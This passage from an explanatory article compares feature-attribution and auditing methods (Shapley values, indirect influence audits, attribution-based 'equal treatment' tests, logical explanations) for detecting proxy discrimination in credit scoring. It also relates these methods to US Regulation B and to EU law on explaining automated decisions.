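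| Applicant from the south | Postcode, marginal | Ethnicity, marginal | Postcode, conditional | Ethnicity, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of group B | −20 | 0 | −14 | −6 |
| Member of group A | −20 | 0 | −26 | +6 |

Conditional values reflect the link between ethnicity and the score, as they did for body mass index in the mortality study. But they give two neighbours different explanations, even though the lender had the same information about both and gave them the same score.

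Conditional attributions can also make a model that ignores ethnicity appear to use it, as Sundararajan and Najmi warn in discussing fairness analyses. Suppose a second lender ignores postcode and gives 72 points to everyone in group A and 48 to everyone in group B. For a member of group B from the south, ethnicity's conditional share is −8.4 with this lender and −6 with the first. An auditor would struggle to tell from these figures which lender uses ethnicity. The marginal shares are −12 for the second lender and 0 for the first.

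Conditional values also don't show how large the disparity is. For the first lender, ethnicity gets −6 for everyone in group B and +6 for everyone in group A. That 12-point difference is only half of the 24-point gap between the groups' average scores, because postcode gets the rest of the credit. If a district code that duplicates the postcode were also listed among the features, ethnicity's values would shrink to −4 and +4.

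### Removing a variable's traces

Adler and colleagues measure the influence of a variable without giving it a share of any prediction. They alter the other features until the variable can't be predicted from any of them, run the original model on the altered data, and record how much its accuracy drops. They don't retrain the model, so an outsider who can only submit inputs and read outputs can carry out the audit.

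The audit alters the data as little as possible. It would remove the traces of ethnicity from the first lender's data by moving 30% of group A from north to south and 30% of group B from south to north. Half of each group would then be in the north, and 30% of the scores would change. For a numerical feature such as income, the audit matches people by their rank within their own group. If the 30th percentile of income is 20,000 in one group and 30,000 in the other, the audit sets the income of people at that rank in both groups to 25,000.

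To test the method, Adler and colleagues generated 6,000 rows of data with a feature A, two exact proxies for it (B is twice A, and C is minus A), a random number and a constant. A decision tree learned to classify the rows perfectly using only A. The table compares the tree's accuracy after their audit with its accuracy after a direct audit, which randomises the feature itself.

| Feature examined | Accuracy after direct audit | Accuracy after removing the feature's traces |
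|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Random number | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The direct audit correctly finds that the tree uses only A, and the indirect audit correctly finds that B and C carry the same information. But the indirect audit also gives some influence to the random number. Adler and colleagues explain that this happens because each row has its own random number, which identifies the row. Small scores can therefore mislead, since the audit found a drop in accuracy of four percentage points for a feature with no real connection to the outcome.

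They also audited a decision tree that predicted from US census data whether people earned more than $50,000. Randomising sex or race changed almost none of the tree's predictions. Removing information about sex from the other features changed 13% of the predictions, and removing information about race changed 8%. A lender who only randomised sex and race would have concluded that neither affected the predictions.

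These scores avoid one weakness of conditional Shapley values. They aren't shares of a fixed total, so adding a variable that the model ignores doesn't change the other variables' scores. In the census data, level of education appears twice, once as a category and once as a number, and both get the same score.

But the audit can miss a proxy made up of several features, because it alters them one at a time. Suppose two features are independent coin flips, and people belong to group A when they match. Each feature has the same distribution in both groups, so the audit changes nothing and finds no influence, even if the model approves only people whose features match. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the audit removes all influence.

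A high score doesn't prove discrimination either. Removing the traces of sex also removes differences between men's and women's working hours, and someone still has to decide whether a model may use those differences.

### Does ethnicity have to be in the attribution?

An auditor can find the disparity in the postcode example by calculating marginal Shapley values without ethnicity as a player, then averaging them within each ethnic group. Postcode's marginal value is −20 for people in the south and +20 for people in the north. It averages −12 in group B and +12 in group A, which accounts for the whole 24-point gap. The same calculation works for any model, because each person's attributions add up to their score minus the overall average. The auditor still needs to know which group each person belongs to.

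An auditor can include the protected attribute as a player and still miss a disparity. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a feature $x_1$ is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The model returns a multiple of $x_1$, which we can take to be $x_1$ itself. The protected attribute is $x_1^2$, so it divides people into a group with the value 1 and a group with the value 4. The attribute's marginal value is zero because the model ignores it. Its conditional value is also zero, because $x_1$ averages zero in both groups. But if a lender approved everyone who scored above 1.5, it would approve half of the group with the value 4 and nobody in the other group.

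Comparing the groups' average attributions would miss this disparity too, since the averages are equal. Mougan and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of attributions. They say that a model gives groups "equal treatment" if the attributions, taken together, are statistically independent of the protected attribute $Z$:

$$\bigl(\phi_1(X), \dots, \phi_n(X)\bigr) \perp Z$$

A more common criterion, demographic parity, requires only that the predictions be independent of $Z$. Equal treatment implies demographic parity, because the attributions determine the prediction, but demographic parity doesn't imply equal treatment. Suppose a model adds points for education and work experience, and one group tends to have more education while the other tends to have more experience. The totals can follow the same distribution in both groups even though the attributions differ.

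Mougan and colleagues test for equal treatment by training a second model, which they call an inspector, to guess people's group from their attributions. They measure its success by the probability that it correctly ranks two people, one from each group. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

They first tried this on simulated data in which one feature was correlated with group membership. When the outcome depended on this feature, the inspector's success rose with the correlation. When the outcome didn't depend on it, the inspector's success stayed near 0.5, while a classifier that predicted the group from the model's inputs raised a false alarm. The attributions distinguished a proxy the model used from one that was merely available to it.

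They then trained models on US census data for four prediction tasks and compared racial groups as defined by the census. The table gives some of the results. The last column shows how well an inspector could guess the group from the predictions alone.

| Prediction task | Groups compared | From attributions | From predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Asian, Other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
| High income | White, Black | 0.613 | 0.570 |
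| Employment | Other, Black | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian, Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
| Same address as a year ago | Asian, Mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |

When groups in the income task were assigned at random, the inspector scored 0.501 using the attributions. In the last three rows, the attributions contain a good deal of information about a person's group, although the predictions contain almost none. Education was one of the main features that revealed a person's group in the income task.

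It is less clear that these results show unequal treatment. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, claims that if an inspector beats chance, the model must treat groups differently. But a linear model's marginal values are just its features shifted and rescaled, so the inspector tests whether the features the model uses differ between groups. A lender that looked only at income and applied the same rule to everyone would fail the test wherever one group earned more. The published census comparison doesn't include an inspector that sees only the inputs, so it's hard to tell how much the models contributed to the differences.

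The philosophical case for the criterion also has a problem. Mougan and colleagues object that equal outcomes may require a model to prefer members of one group to members of another, and they offer equal treatment as a remedy. But their objection also applies to their own criterion, because any model that satisfies it also satisfies demographic parity and therefore produces equal outcomes.

The result of the test also depends on the kind of inspector. For one census model, different kinds scored between 0.634 and 0.821. Most of the experiments use logistic regression, which adds up separate evidence from each attribution. Mougan and colleagues describe a case that it would miss. The model subtracts one coin flip from another, and people's group depends on whether the flips match, so only the two attributions together reveal the group. A score near 0.5 may therefore mean only that the inspector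 was too simple.

Mougan and colleagues also checked whether the choice between marginal and conditional attributions matters. With linear models for the four census tasks, the inspector's scores with the two kinds differed by about one part in a million or less. In the income task, the inspector's coefficients were also almost the same, apart from one sign that may be a misprint. This suggests that the two sets of attributions hardly differed in these data, so we can learn little from the comparison about strongly related features.

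The test does have the practical advantage of not requiring the true outcomes, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) emphasises. A bank could therefore run it on new applicants before acting on the model's predictions, and long before it knows who repays.

### Proxy discrimination in a single decision

Comparisons between groups can't show whether the decision about a particular applicant relied on a proxy. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) address this with logical explanations instead of numerical attributions. In their framework, an explanation is a set of the applicant's entries that guarantees the decision whatever the other entries are, but would not if any entry in the set were left out.

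Sonna and Grastien add background knowledge, rules that all real people satisfy. In the German credit data they use, no woman is both single and borrowing to buy a car. An applicant called Yahya gets a favourable decision, and the explanation for it consists of his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, the purpose of his loan (a car) and his marital status (single). The explanation doesn't include gender, but given the rule, it can apply only to men. They call this a factor of proxy discrimination.

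Testing for bias requires background knowledge because the usual test, changing only the applicant's gender, may depend on people who don't exist. A programmer can start with a model that ignores gender and reverse its decision for one imaginary applicant, a single woman who wants to buy a car. The new model makes the same decision as the original for every real person, but it fails the test because changing the gender of an otherwise identical man now changes the decision. Sonna and Grastien prove that such a pair of models exists whenever the background knowledge allows for a proxy. Defenders of the function-only view face the same difficulty with models that agree on every input that can occur but have different marginal values.

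Finding a proxy doesn't settle whether the decision is unfair. Sonna and Grastien look for an equivalent explanation for the other group and check whether it leads to the same decision. Yahya's counterpart is a woman who matches him on age, savings and length of loan but isn't single. She also gets a favourable decision, so they judge his to be fair.

The framework has serious limits in practice. A feature counts as a proxy only if someone can infer the protected attribute from it with certainty, at least in some context. Living in the south wouldn't count in the postcode example, because one in five people there belongs to group A. The rule about single women holds only in the dataset, since single women do buy cars. Someone also has to decide which woman is Yahya's equivalent, and that choice largely determines the verdict. Sonna and Grastien present the case as a proof of concept. They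 show only one of Yahya's explanations, although by their definition a decision is biased only if all of the applicant's explanations are biased.

They still separate two questions, as the group comparisons do, by first asking which entries produced the decision and then what those entries reveal about a protected attribute. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of proxy use based only on inputs and outputs could meet all of their conditions, so they would say that an auditor sometimes has to examine the program as well.

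### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Most applicants never see an audit, but the law often entitles them to reasons for a decision. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under the rule's official commentary, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored." If the lender used a credit scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors the system scored.

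This closely fits the function-only view. The postcode lender couldn't give ethnicity as a reason, because it never scored ethnicity. A high conditional value for a feature the model ignores wouldn't make that feature a permissible reason either.

The commentary is also relevant to features that a model uses but that are unrelated to the outcome. It requires lenders to disclose a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. A suppressor variable that lowered an applicant's score could therefore belong on the notice, even though Wilming and colleagues would not call it important.

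Under the commentary, lenders may choose how to select the principal reasons, but it describes two acceptable methods, which both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. The first uses the average for all applicants, and the second uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. For a scorecard that adds up points, the first method gives exactly the marginal Shapley values, and the second gives marginal Shapley values for a different reference population.

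The choice between them can change the reasons. Take the refused applicant with low income and high debt, and suppose again that the bank approves anyone who scores at least 55. When she is compared with all applicants, her marginal shares are −21 for income and −16 for debt. The applicants who only just pass have high income and high debt, and score 60. When she is compared with them, income's share is −50 and debt's is 0, because her debt is the same as theirs. The bank's model has an interaction between income and debt, and the commentary doesn't explain how to divide the effect of an interaction.

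The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. The bureau took the position that a model's complexity doesn't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons, and that a lender can't choose the closest item on a sample form if it doesn't reflect the real reason. The circulars are guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it would remain even if the bureau withdrew them.

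A notice that gives "postcode" as the reason can be accurate without revealing anything about ethnicity. The Act separately prohibits discrimination, but an applicant can't detect a pattern across thousands of decisions from one letter. Regulation B generally prevents lenders from asking about race, with exceptions such as home loans, so an auditor who wants to compare racial groups may have to estimate each applicant's race.

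### Explanations under European law

C-203/22, which the Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025, is a leading European Union case on explaining automated decisions. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

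The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

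The court's emphasis on what was actually done with her data fits the function-only view. Its suggestion is closer to running the model again with changed entries, such as a high income for the refused loan applicant, than to computing Shapley values. The court didn't say whether to change only her income or also the debt she might have avoided with a higher income. It also didn't address whether an explanation must reveal that one item of data is a proxy for another.

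Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

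Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed duties for high-risk systems. Because Article 86 covers only those systems, the postponement may affect when applicants can rely on it.

Article 86 fits the function-only view less closely than Regulation B does. The role of the system includes how much weight a loan officer gave to its score, which no feature attribution measures. The "main elements" of a decision could be the entries that lowered the score, but the article doesn't define them or specify a reference population or a way of handling related features. A bank could send the refused applicant marginal, conditional or causal values, and she couldn't tell from the wording of Article 86 which kind she had received.
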